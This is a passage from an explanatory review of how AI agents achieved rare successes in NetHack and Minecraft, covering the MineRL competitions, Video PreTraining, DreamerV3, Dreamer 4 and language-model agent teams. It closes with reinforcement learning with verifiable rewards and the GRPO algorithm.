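A poor player can therefore win by searching, as the 2019 bot SWAGGINZZZ showed when it made copies of its own game. Returning to a saved moment also lets the search choose among random outcomes. Pressing the same keys again would lead to the same death, but a different sequence of keys changes the dice rolls that follow. If only one fight in ten with some monster ends well, the search can try the fight about ten times and continue from the one that went well, while a player on the server gets only one try.

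The calculation makes searching look easier than it is, because survival is not enough. A hero can reach the next stretch alive but starving, or without an item that the ending requires. A search that always continued from the latest survivor could get stuck with a hero who can no longer win, so it has to keep several branches open and have some way to judge which are worth continuing. Go-Explore had to make the same choice on Atari, where its best results depended on rules that people had written for each game.

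Ryan and colleagues also guide their search. They compare their system to a programming language that lets a programmer describe part of a task and leave the rest to search. They also gave the system to AI agents, and credit this combination with wins in as little as 30 seconds.

### What came from people and what from trial and error

GPT-6 Astra's win depended heavily on human knowledge. The models of 2024 could already answer questions about NetHack from what people had written, and GPT-6 Astra could also read the source code, as experienced human players often do. Its trial and error on the public server consisted of two lost games. OpenAI had also trained the model with reward on other tasks, but Kenny did not train it further, so anything it learned between attempts had to be stored in its files or code.

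Automatic checks may still have contributed to the win. Building a harness is ordinary programming, which fits Wei's five conditions well, and labs train their models extensively on checkable programming tasks. If that practice helped the model win at NetHack, skill carried over from a task where success was common to one where it was extremely rare. Karpathy allows for this exception when a model cannot usefully practise a task.

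The Antithesis result needed far more trial and error, since the search tries and discards a great many futures for each win. It also took years of human work. Ryan began applying the company's tools to NetHack in 2020, and the first years went into learning how to guide the search. The game could report a win from the beginning, but the company had to develop its own way of repeating a game exactly, so that a search could return to an earlier moment. It first tried making ordinary Linux programs run repeatably, and later built the simulated computer.

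The search produces a list of key presses for one particular seed. On another seed the same keys would soon kill the hero, so Antithesis has to search again for each new seed. One could train a policy on the winning games, as Go-Explore did on Atari, but the policy would have to play without the lucky dice rolls that the search found.

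## The Minecraft diamond: the MineRL competitions and learning from video

In Minecraft, players break blocks, collect materials and make tools from them. Like NetHack, the game creates a new world for every attempt. It sets no goal, so researchers chose the task of starting with nothing and mining a diamond. A program can check this instantly from the player's inventory. In three years of public competitions, no agent mined a diamond under the main rules. In 2022, an OpenAI agent mined one in almost 20% of its attempts, after learning from 70,000 hours of internet video.

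### The steps to a diamond

Each tool lets the player collect the material for a better one. Most times in the table below are medians for skilled players, whom Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid to play and recorded for *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. A player acts 20 times a second. The last column shows the points an agent earned for each item in the MineRL diamond competitions.

| Item | How the player gets it | Time from the start | Points |
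|---|---|---|---|
| Log | hit a tree for about 3 seconds | | 1 |
| Planks | craft from logs | | 2 |
| Sticks | craft from planks | | 4 |
| Crafting table | craft from planks | 50 seconds (970 actions) | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | craft at the table | 1.2 minutes (1,390 actions) | 8 |
| Stone | mine with the wooden pickaxe | | 16 |
| Stone pickaxe | craft at the table | 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) | 32 |
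| Furnace | craft at the table | | 32 |
| Iron ore | mine with the stone pickaxe | | 64 |
| Iron ingot | smelt ore in the furnace | | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | craft at the table | usually under 10 minutes | 256 |
| Diamond | mine with the iron pickaxe | often over 10,000 actions later | 1,024 |

The last step is the longest because diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, among lava and monsters. Each attempt in the competitions lasted at most 15 minutes, or 18,000 actions, and ended early if the agent died.

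Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, called it "practically impossible" to get a diamond by naive random exploration. Random exploration can fail to get even the first log. With an ordinary keyboard and mouse, a player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent pressing or releasing the button at random does this with probability (1/2)^60, or about once in a billion billion tries. At normal game speed, it would take about 3.7 billion years to get one log, even if it never turned away from the tree.

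Easier controls change this figure greatly. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in *MineRL*, started agents in a forest with an iron axe and let them choose among ten simplified actions. Random play then averaged 3.8 logs per attempt. Two standard reinforcement learning methods did no better after about 12 million frames, averaging 3.7 and 2.6 logs in their best 100 consecutive attempts. A network trained to copy recordings of people averaged 43.9 out of a possible 64. So the agents had rewards to learn from and still failed to learn, much like DQN on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers suspect that the agents struggled to connect rewards with actions taken much earlier.

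### Three years of competitions

The MineRL diamond competitions ran at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2021. The organizers supplied more than 500 hours of recordings from a public Minecraft server, including the players' actions.

Because the organizers wanted methods that learn efficiently, they limited each agent to 8 million frames of its own play, about 110 hours, and to four to six days of training on modest hardware. The frame limit allowed only about 440 attempts if each lasted the full 15 minutes. Finalists submitted their training code, and the organizers ran it from scratch on a version of the game with different textures.

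The rules also prohibited hand-written behaviour. From 2020 the organizers enforced this by disguising the controls and the agent's inventory, as Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*. An action such as "craft planks" became a list of 64 numbers with no readable meaning, so nobody could write a rule like "if you have planks, make a crafting table".

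An agent earned the points for each item once per attempt. All the items before the diamond were worth 547 points together, and the diamond brought the total to 1,571. The best average scores in the final rounds were:

| Competition | Best average score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | none |
| 2020 | 39.55 | none |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | none |
| 2021, introductory track | 645.55 | in 21 of 100 attempts |

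The 2020 figure excludes a team that scored 72.51, because the organizers later disqualified it for breaking the rules. The rules changed from year to year, so small differences between the scores mean little. An agent that made everything up to the stone pickaxe and furnace would score 99, and even the best research entry averaged less than that. Single attempts sometimes went much further. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning agent in 2019 came within a step or two of a diamond.

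Recordings of people playing clearly helped. The second-place team in 2019 trained its agent entirely on them, without any practice in the game, and scored 42.41. A team that used only reinforcement learning came ninth with 7.87.

The milestone rewards should have made a first success much easier, since an agent could earn something long before it found a diamond. They also bring the task closer to Wei's fifth condition, continuous reward. But these rewards help only if the agent can reach the first milestone. The organizers' own Rainbow agent, the improved DQN from the Atari experiments, averaged 0.42 points in 2020. The smallest reward was 1 point, so at least 58% of its attempts earned nothing.

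Two methods did mine diamonds on the same task outside the competitions. The first, by its own account, was *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). In *Align-RUDDER*, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020) compared a few successful recordings the way biologists align protein sequences. They looked for events that occurred in the same order in each one and rewarded the agent for reproducing them. Baker and colleagues put the success rate of such methods at about 0.1%. An agent already succeeding at that rate would have had only a 36% chance of finding at least one diamond in 440 attempts.

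### What hand-written code changed

In 2021 the organizers added an introductory track where participants could use any method, including hand-written code, and train for as long as they liked. The controls had their ordinary names again. In *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report that agents in this track mined the competition's first diamonds.

Several teams entered both tracks, which makes it easier to see how much the rules mattered. X3 scored 76.97 in the research track and 442.38 in the introductory track, while WinOrGoHome scored 22.97 and 645.55, respectively.

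For the introductory track, X3 wrote fixed rules for every stage except chopping trees, which its agent learned by imitation. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of attempts and found a diamond in 10%. Kanervisto and colleagues explain why this division of labour works. An agent makes a wooden pickaxe only once per attempt, so there are few examples to learn from, but a programmer can write the rule in a line or two: put down a crafting table, face it and choose the right action. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program and easier to learn.

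WinOrGoHome used reinforcement learning throughout, but its members designed 20 actions for the agent and blocked some of them in situations where they made no sense. They also gave it more detailed rewards. Their agent trained on about 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the limit in the research track. The extra practice must have contributed to the higher score, but the results don't show how much. X3's agent, however, mined diamonds with very little learning, so knowledge of the game was enough to reach a diamond.

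The trained agent found diamonds about twice as often as the mostly hand-written one. In NetHack that same year, the opposite happened, and hand-written programs beat every trained agent. The Minecraft result also fits verifier's law better than the research track does. Once people had given the agent suitable actions and enough practice, automatic rewards taught it to outperform X3's fixed rules.

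### Video PreTraining step by step

The competition recordings were tiny compared with the amount of Minecraft video on the internet. But online videos rarely show the player's key presses, a problem that DeepMind's researchers avoided on Atari by turning a video into checkpoints. Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained a model to work out the missing actions. Their method, Video PreTraining or VPT, has six steps:

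1. **Record some players.** Contractors played for 1,962 hours while a program recorded the screen, key presses and mouse movements.
2. **Train a model to infer actions.** This inverse dynamics model looks at 128 frames, about six seconds of video, and predicts the action at each frame. It can use later frames too. If the inventory appears on the screen, for example, the player has probably just pressed the inventory key.
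3. **Label internet video.** The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of video and kept about 70,000, leaving out other game modes and pictures with logos or the presenter's face. The model then labelled this video with the actions it inferred.
4. **Imitate the videos.** A second network, the policy, learned to predict each inferred action from the current and earlier frames only.
5. **Concentrate on the beginning of the game.** The policy trained further on about 3,000 hours of video in which players had just started a new world.
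6. **Practise with rewards.** Reinforcement learning refined the policy over about 1.4 million attempts of ten minutes each.

In step 4, the policy π minimizes

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where oₜ is the video frame at time t and aₜ is the inferred action. As with the NetHack recordings, every frame provides something to learn from.

The inverse dynamics model needs much less data than the policy because working out what a player just did is easier than predicting what a player will want to do next. Tests suggested that about 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as good as the 1,962 hours used.

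On recordings it had not seen, the model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pixels to Keys* that an average like this can hide serious errors on rare keys. Such errors could matter in Minecraft, where players walk far more often than they open a crafting menu. Still, the labels were evidently good enough for the policy to learn to craft. More recent work has extended the method to other games. *D2E* (2025) describes a model that can infer actions even in games not in its training data.

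Imitation alone produced a weak player. After step 4, the policy could chop trees and make planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it never made a wooden pickaxe. Policies made crafting tables only when they had trained on more than 5,000 hours of video, about ten times the size of the competition's dataset.

Still, 0.19 tables per hour is about one table in every 32 ten-minute attempts. At that rate, a learner with more than a million attempts can expect tens of thousands of successes. The agent could therefore reach the first few milestones before it had received any reward.

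### Rewards and the penalty for drifting

The OpenAI agent had to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, but the agent had ten minutes. It used the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person, so it had to drag items in menus to craft them, whereas agents in MineRL could craft an item with a single action.

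The agent earned rewards for 15 items on the way. It could earn up to 1 point for each kind of wooden or stone item, up to 4 for each kind of iron item, 8/3 for every diamond and 8 for every diamond pickaxe. These rewards could occasionally mislead it, a bit like the penalties in Pitfall. After making a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get stone is to dig straight down, but this leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs for its next tool.

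Reinforcement learning can also erase what a policy learned by imitation. The policy had been trained on videos of people smelting iron, but it got no reward for smelting until it had completed all the earlier steps. Meanwhile, updates that made it better at chopping trees could overwrite the skill. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) reports a similar problem in the 2019 competition. When the third-place team applied plain reinforcement learning to a policy trained by imitation, performance collapsed.

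Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(π_pretrained, π)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they assign to each action, and is zero if they are identical. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of training, so after 4,000 rounds it was about 0.027. The agent stayed close to human behaviour early on, when it had learned little about the rewards, and had more freedom later.

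### The same training from random weights

The researchers compared four versions of the last step:

| Starting policy | Penalty for drifting | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no | almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Trained on all the videos | yes | iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Also trained on early-game videos | no | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
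| Also trained on early-game videos | yes | diamonds in almost 20% of attempts, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

The best agent also made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of attempts. Skilled people with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent did at least as well as they did up to finding diamonds, but was much less likely to make a diamond pickaxe.

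The comparison between the first and last rows is the most direct test of what pretraining adds. Both agents played the same game with the same controls, milestone rewards and learning algorithm. The agent with random weights had no pretrained policy to stay close to, so the researchers gave it the usual substitute, a bonus for varying its actions. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned the normal first step. The quality of the check can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both agents. Most other comparisons in this field, including the one between the two MineRL tracks, also change the controls or the amount of practice.

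Slow simulation can't explain it either. Minecraft runs much more slowly than NetHack, at most about 300 steps a second per copy in MineRL, so it is fair to object that the competitions didn't meet Karpathy's condition that the learner can make many attempts. But OpenAI used more than 56,000 processors, mostly to run the game, and collected the equivalent of about 27 years of play in six days.

The second row shows the same difficulty further along the chain. The agent trained on all the videos learned every step up to iron ore, then stopped at smelting. Baker and colleagues think it was too unlikely to smelt an ingot, even with the materials. The next agent got past this point after extra training to imitate early-game videos. The third row is a little harder to interpret because the researchers also had to lower the learning rate. At the usual rate, the agent without the penalty didn't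 even learn to collect logs.

Each result comes from a single training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. The pretrained agent also used far more computing power in total, including nine days on 720 graphics processors to train the original video policy. The other agent might eventually have learned something with the same amount of extra practice, but the odds for the first log suggest that this would not have helped much.

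The agent needed automatic rewards as well as pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, the video policy rarely made a crafting table, and afterwards the best agent found a diamond in about one attempt in five. Imitation made early successes common enough to learn from, and the agent then used the rewards to learn far more than it could by imitation alone. Karpathy expects AI to depend on imitation where a machine can't verify the result, but this agent needed imitation to get started even though a machine could verify every step.

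The test's result depends on the human controls, which make a log almost impossible to get by chance, so it does not show that every agent needs human videos to find a diamond. Earlier agents had simpler controls for attacking and crafting. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) used such controls and found that agents learned much better if they practised the items on which their success rate was changing and earned a bonus for items they could not yet get reliably. WinOrGoHome's agent mined its diamonds with hand-designed actions. DreamerV3, which also used simplified controls, later found diamonds without any human recordings.

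## Minecraft with world models and language-model agents

DreamerV3 learned to mine diamonds without recordings of people playing. It practised mostly inside its own predictions of the game. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone, with no practice in Minecraft. In autumn 2026, agents built on general language models got much further and killed the Ender Dragon, the monster whose defeat ends the game's main story.

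### How a world-model agent learns

A world model is a network that predicts what an environment will do next, so that an agent can practise inside the prediction. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3 as three networks that train together. One is the world model. The second is a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the third is an actor, which is the policy. Training repeats four steps:

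1. Encode what the agent sees. The world model compresses each observation into a short code, zₜ.
2. Predict what follows. The model keeps a running memory, hₜ, of earlier codes and actions, and uses it to guess the next code. It also predicts the reward and whether the attempt will continue.
3. Practise in imagination. Starting from a moment the agent has really experienced, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their results for about 16 steps. Actions that turn out better than the critic expected become more probable.
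4. Play the game. The actor plays real Minecraft, and the new experience shows where the world model's predictions were wrong.

In symbols, the second step is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)  and  ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the action at time t and ẑₜ is the predicted code. In imagination there is no real code to compare with, so the model carries on from its own prediction.

Sixteen steps are less than a second of Minecraft, far too short to make a new tool. The critic makes up for this. For each imagined step, the agent calculates

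Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × vₜ + λ × Rₜ₊₁]

where rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, λ is 0.95 and γ, the discount factor, is 0.997. The last imagined step uses the critic's estimate alone. Once the agent has earned a reward, the critic raises its estimate for the situations just before it, and later rounds of training spread the increase further back. A reward 1,000 steps away still keeps about 5% of its value.

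Dreamer's world model learns from every observation, even in attempts that earn no reward. In tests on 14 tasks, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations and much less on learning to predict rewards. But the world model can learn the reward for a diamond only once the agent has collected one in the actual game. The agent can then reuse that rare success many times in imagined practice.

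DreamerV3 explores by giving itself a small bonus for varying its actions. Many agents divide their rewards by the typical spread so that the same setting works in every game. When nearly all attempts earn nothing, the spread is tiny, and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into large ones. The policy can then settle on an arbitrary pattern of actions. DreamerV3 scales large rewards down but never small ones up, so the bonus for variety dominates until real rewards arrive.

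### Diamonds without recordings

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond, but at the end of training the agents found one in only 0.4% of attempts, each of which could last 30 minutes. An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reported that 24 of 40 agents found a diamond. The first did so after 29 million steps, more than three times as much play as the MineRL competitions allowed.

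The agents earned one point for each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond, and gained or lost a hundredth of a point with each heart of health. Three other learning algorithms played with the same controls and rewards:

| Algorithm | Average points after 100 million steps | Agents that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | all |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | none |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | none |
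| PPO | 5.1 | none |

Several of the other agents got as far as an iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond. All the algorithms had the same number of steps but not the same amount of computing. DreamerV3 trains on each step many times, and PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, runs about ten times faster when the game's speed isn't the limit. Even so, the learning algorithm clearly made a difference, since the other agents also received milestone rewards but did not reach a diamond.

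### How much human knowledge was left?

Hafner and colleagues call DreamerV3 the first algorithm, to their knowledge, to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum. It had none of the hand-written rules that helped WinOrGoHome's agent in 2021, and it used the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks.

People still helped DreamerV3 in other ways, most importantly by changing the game. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button down for many steps, and DreamerV3 chose among 25 actions at each step. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an untrained agent would repeat the right action 400 times in a row with a probability of about 10^−560. Baker and colleagues count only about 60 repetitions for a log, but the probability of that is still about 10^−84. Hafner and colleagues therefore made blocks break within a few steps. If a block takes three steps, the probability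 is 1 in 15,625, and an agent with 100 million steps will break blocks often.

Hafner and colleagues defend this change by arguing that holding a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare learning algorithms. But the change matters a great deal for verifier's law, because it made an impossible task learnable without altering how the program checked for a log or a diamond.

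The controls also let the agent craft an item with one action instead of dragging materials around a menu. The agent received a small picture, exact counts of its items, and a record of the most it had held of each, which showed the milestones it had already reached.

The milestone rewards also follow the route that people know leads to a diamond. Hafner and colleagues report no run with a reward for the diamond alone, so the exact contribution of the other 11 rewards is unknown. A rough calculation suggests that they were essential. Suppose that an agent that has mastered all the earlier items gets the next one by luck in 1% of attempts, and that it can learn from a single success. If every item is rewarded, the agent needs about 1,200 attempts to learn all 12. If only the diamond is rewarded, it has to get all 12 items by luck in the same attempt, which happens once in 10^24 attempts. One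 of Hafner and colleagues' training runs was long enough for about 2,800 full-length attempts.

DreamerV3 therefore weakens the view that agents need human demonstrations. It is much weaker evidence against the broader view that they need human knowledge, because its designers built some into the controls and rewards. Video PreTraining's agent that started from random weights also had milestone rewards, but it used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and could not reliably collect even a log.

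### Dreamer 4: recordings without practice

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it practice in Minecraft. They had robots in mind, because letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error can be slow and dangerous. Dreamer 4 had the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and learned from 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI's contractors had made for Video PreTraining.

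Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the recorded videos. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to recognize when a task was complete. Finally, it practised these tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. A penalty similar to OpenAI's kept its policy close to the one it had learned by imitation.

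In the last stage, a network replaced both the game and the program that checks for success. People playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 short tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes became unclear or turned into something else.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agents in real Minecraft, in 1,000 attempts of one hour each. These are the percentages of attempts in which the agents got each item:

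| Item | Video PreTraining, imitation only | World model and imitation, no task list | World model and imitation, with task list | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 91.6 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Sticks | 52.6 | 90.1 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone | 6.9 | 77.4 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
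| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The researchers wrote the task list in advance as a sequence of 25 instructions: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table, and so on up to the diamond. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out each step, but during the test it was given the steps in the researchers' order. The list raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%, a larger gain than practice in imagination brought afterwards.

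Practice in imagination helped most with the late items. It hardly changed the results for wood and stone but raised the iron pickaxe rate from 16.9% to 29.0%. The diamond figure is less certain, because 0.7% means only seven successes in 1,000 attempts. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would have a 5% chance of finding none, so the imitation agent's true rate may be slightly above the zero it scored.

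Hafner and colleagues emphasize that Dreamer 4 did far better than Video PreTraining with about a hundredth of the data, which is true of the version of Video PreTraining that only imitated videos. Part of that lead came from the recordings rather than the world model. An agent that copied the contractors' real key presses, with no world model and no task list, made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of attempts, while Video PreTraining's imitation policy, which learned from inferred key presses, never made one.

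The full version of Video PreTraining, which also practised in the game itself, found diamonds far more often in ten minutes than Dreamer 4 did in an hour. An agent could find a first diamond after training on recordings and in a learned simulator, but one that could practise in the real game, with the real check for success, became far more reliable.

A world model may eventually learn most of what it needs from ordinary video, with fewer recordings of key presses. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model predicted the results of actions nearly as well as when it had all of them.

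### Language models that write programs

Voyager, from 2023, was an early agent that used a language model to play Minecraft. The model wrote short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. Voyager saved these programs as reusable skills and took its next task from an automatic curriculum. Its interface automated much of the exploring and mining. Hafner and colleagues point out that Voyager had ready-made commands for exploring until a resource turned up and for mining a chosen material within 32 metres. Voyager also received a description of its surroundings, so it didn't have to interpret images.

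An agent like this can use a command to mine wood, so it never has to discover that it must hold a button down to get a log. Its language model has also usually been trained on text explaining that Minecraft begins with collecting wood. The best results from such agents were mostly in obtaining items like diamond tools. Killing the Ender Dragon after starting with no items seemed so distant in 2022 that MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft tasks for AI, listed it among its "moonshot" goals.

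### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) that four agents had killed the dragon in a new, randomly generated world. The researchers told the agents to defeat it by any means the rules allowed, but gave them no strategy, roles or skill library. Each agent ran on the language model Gemini 4 Argon and controlled one character by writing programs for Mineflayer. The agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The model calls would have cost about $520 at introductory list prices.

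The team had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld, within two hours. To reach the dragon, players also need Eyes of Ender, which they make from blaze powder and ender pearls, both of which come from monsters. Three of the agents built shelters with ceilings too low for Endermen, the tall monsters that drop the pearls, and had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. Bringing back the powder took longer, partly because one agent burned to death while carrying 12 portions of it.

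The portal to the dragon is in an underground stronghold. Players find it by throwing eyes of ender, which fly towards the closest stronghold. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their flight paths and calculated that the two lines crossed 43 metres from the portal room. Another agent drowned while carrying all 12 eyes. It and a teammate each sent the exact location to a third agent, which picked up the eyes two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

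The fight took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent worked out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and it found a way to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed the last crystal 4 hours and 40 minutes later and killed the dragon 39 minutes after that.

### Why 605 deaths did not stop them

The dragon's death is as easy to check as a diamond, since the game server logs it. But the agents did not learn from that check, because the run was over when the check registered a success. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon had already learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, and that the run does not test whether it could play an unfamiliar game.

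The agents then added to this knowledge as they played. Every program returned text showing what had happened or gone wrong, so the agents could correct it within minutes. About 22% of the programs ended in an error. The agents shared the fixes, and one function for avoiding a quirk of Mineflayer's crafting commands appeared in 655 programs. They also wrote rules for fighting the dragon, such as approaching it only while it was perched. As with the log files that helped language models in NetHack, a failed attempt gave the agents information even though it earned no reward.

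The rules about death mattered just as much. Each character died about once every 11 minutes. One death ends a game of NetHack, and it also ended an attempt in the MineRL competitions and in DreamerV3's training. Here a dead player respawned in the same world, where the portals, chests and bridges were still in place. The agents could lose what they were carrying, but they had to complete each stage only once. Respawning helps less than restoring a saved state, because the agents could not undo a mistake.

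Mineflayer made the steps easier. It reported the dragon's internal state and exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, including blocks hidden behind solid rock. A pathfinding add-on planned routes around obstacles. The game also ran on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger cannot kill a player.

Faldor and colleagues report a single run, their first attempt. Even an agent team that wins only one run in five has a 20% chance of winning its first, so one win is weak evidence of how reliable these agents are. The paper also mentions two earlier wins by independent developers. In September 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other project won on Peaceful difficulty, in a fixed world that speedrunners use. Both had more game-specific help than the Gemini agents, so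 Faldor and colleagues can still call their run a first.

### GPT-6 Astra's 141 hours

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that won NetHack in September, failed to finish Minecraft in a test the same month. Vals AI, an independent testing company, had it play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Petryszyn (2026) reports in *Jeden Creeper wystarczył, by zatrzymać GPT-6 Astra. AI zaczęło przejawiać oznaki "frustracji"* that in 141 hours the model built a farm for blazes, the monsters that supply blaze powder, and collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls. Six rods make enough powder for 12 Eyes of Ender, but each eye also needs a pearl, so the model had enough for only three.

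Tom's Hardware reports in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that GPT-6 Astra got further than any other model in Vals AI's Minecraft test. The model had put its most valuable items in a chest near its bed. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed both, so the model lost the items and the place where it would return after dying. It then spent several hours growing potatoes. Press reports described this as frustration, but growing food is also a normal way to start again in Minecraft, and the behaviour alone doesn't show why the model continued for so long.

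The interfaces in these experiments differed at least as much as the agents did:

| Agent | What it received | What its actions could do | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | small picture | press keys, move the mouse | internet video, milestone rewards |
| DreamerV3 | small picture, item counts, health | move, break blocks quickly, craft in one step | milestone rewards |
| Dreamer 4 | larger picture | press keys, move the mouse | recordings, task list |
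| Voyager | description of its surroundings | search for a resource, mine a chosen material | language-model pretraining |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | exact data on blocks and creatures | follow a planned route, dig, craft, attack | language-model pretraining, teammates |
| GPT-6 Astra | screen | press keys, move the mouse | language-model pretraining |

The Gemini team's four characters played for about 109 hours in total, somewhat less than GPT-6 Astra's 141, so the team did not win by playing longer. The interface is a likely reason for the difference in results, since an agent that works from the screen has to find and hit every target itself. Faldor and colleagues agree that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

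But the two runs do not isolate the effect of the interface, because they used different models and GPT-6 Astra had no teammates to recover its belongings or store supplies elsewhere. A fairer test would give the same model both interfaces. The win on Peaceful difficulty comes closest. A second model chose the individual actions in that run, and the project's title mentions Astra, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra did the planning. But the known world and the lack of monsters also made the game much easier.

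## Reinforcement learning on language models: where the first correct answer comes from

The language models that won at NetHack and Minecraft had learned a lot about both games before playing them. Developers also train such models by trial and error, mostly on mathematics and programming. These subjects are the best evidence for verifier's law, but training on them also requires a first correct answer, which the model can usually produce because of its earlier training.

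### Rewards from answer keys and tests

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the language model is the policy, one complete answer is an episode, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

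NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run of this kind on a small model. The run used 40,000 mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward and 24,000 programming problems rewarded by the share of tests passed. Code that didn't compile or ran for more than five seconds received no reward, so even with partial credit, the reward stays at zero until the model can write a working program.

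A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, and answer i earns a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from an answer.

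Suppose one of 16 answers is right. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The model also learns nothing if all 16 are right. NVIDIA therefore dropped both kinds of problem from the batches in its run, which avoids useless updates but doesn't help the model solve the hardest problems.

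### How many successes a run needs

The reachability formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also gives the chance that a group of N answers contains at least one correct answer. With a pass rate of 0.1% and 16 answers, this chance is about 1.6%. NVIDIA used batches of 256 problems, so if every problem were this hard, the model would learn from only about four per batch.

A few successes may not be enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is often the better choice. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, so they could calculate in advance how many groups in a run would contain a successful switch.

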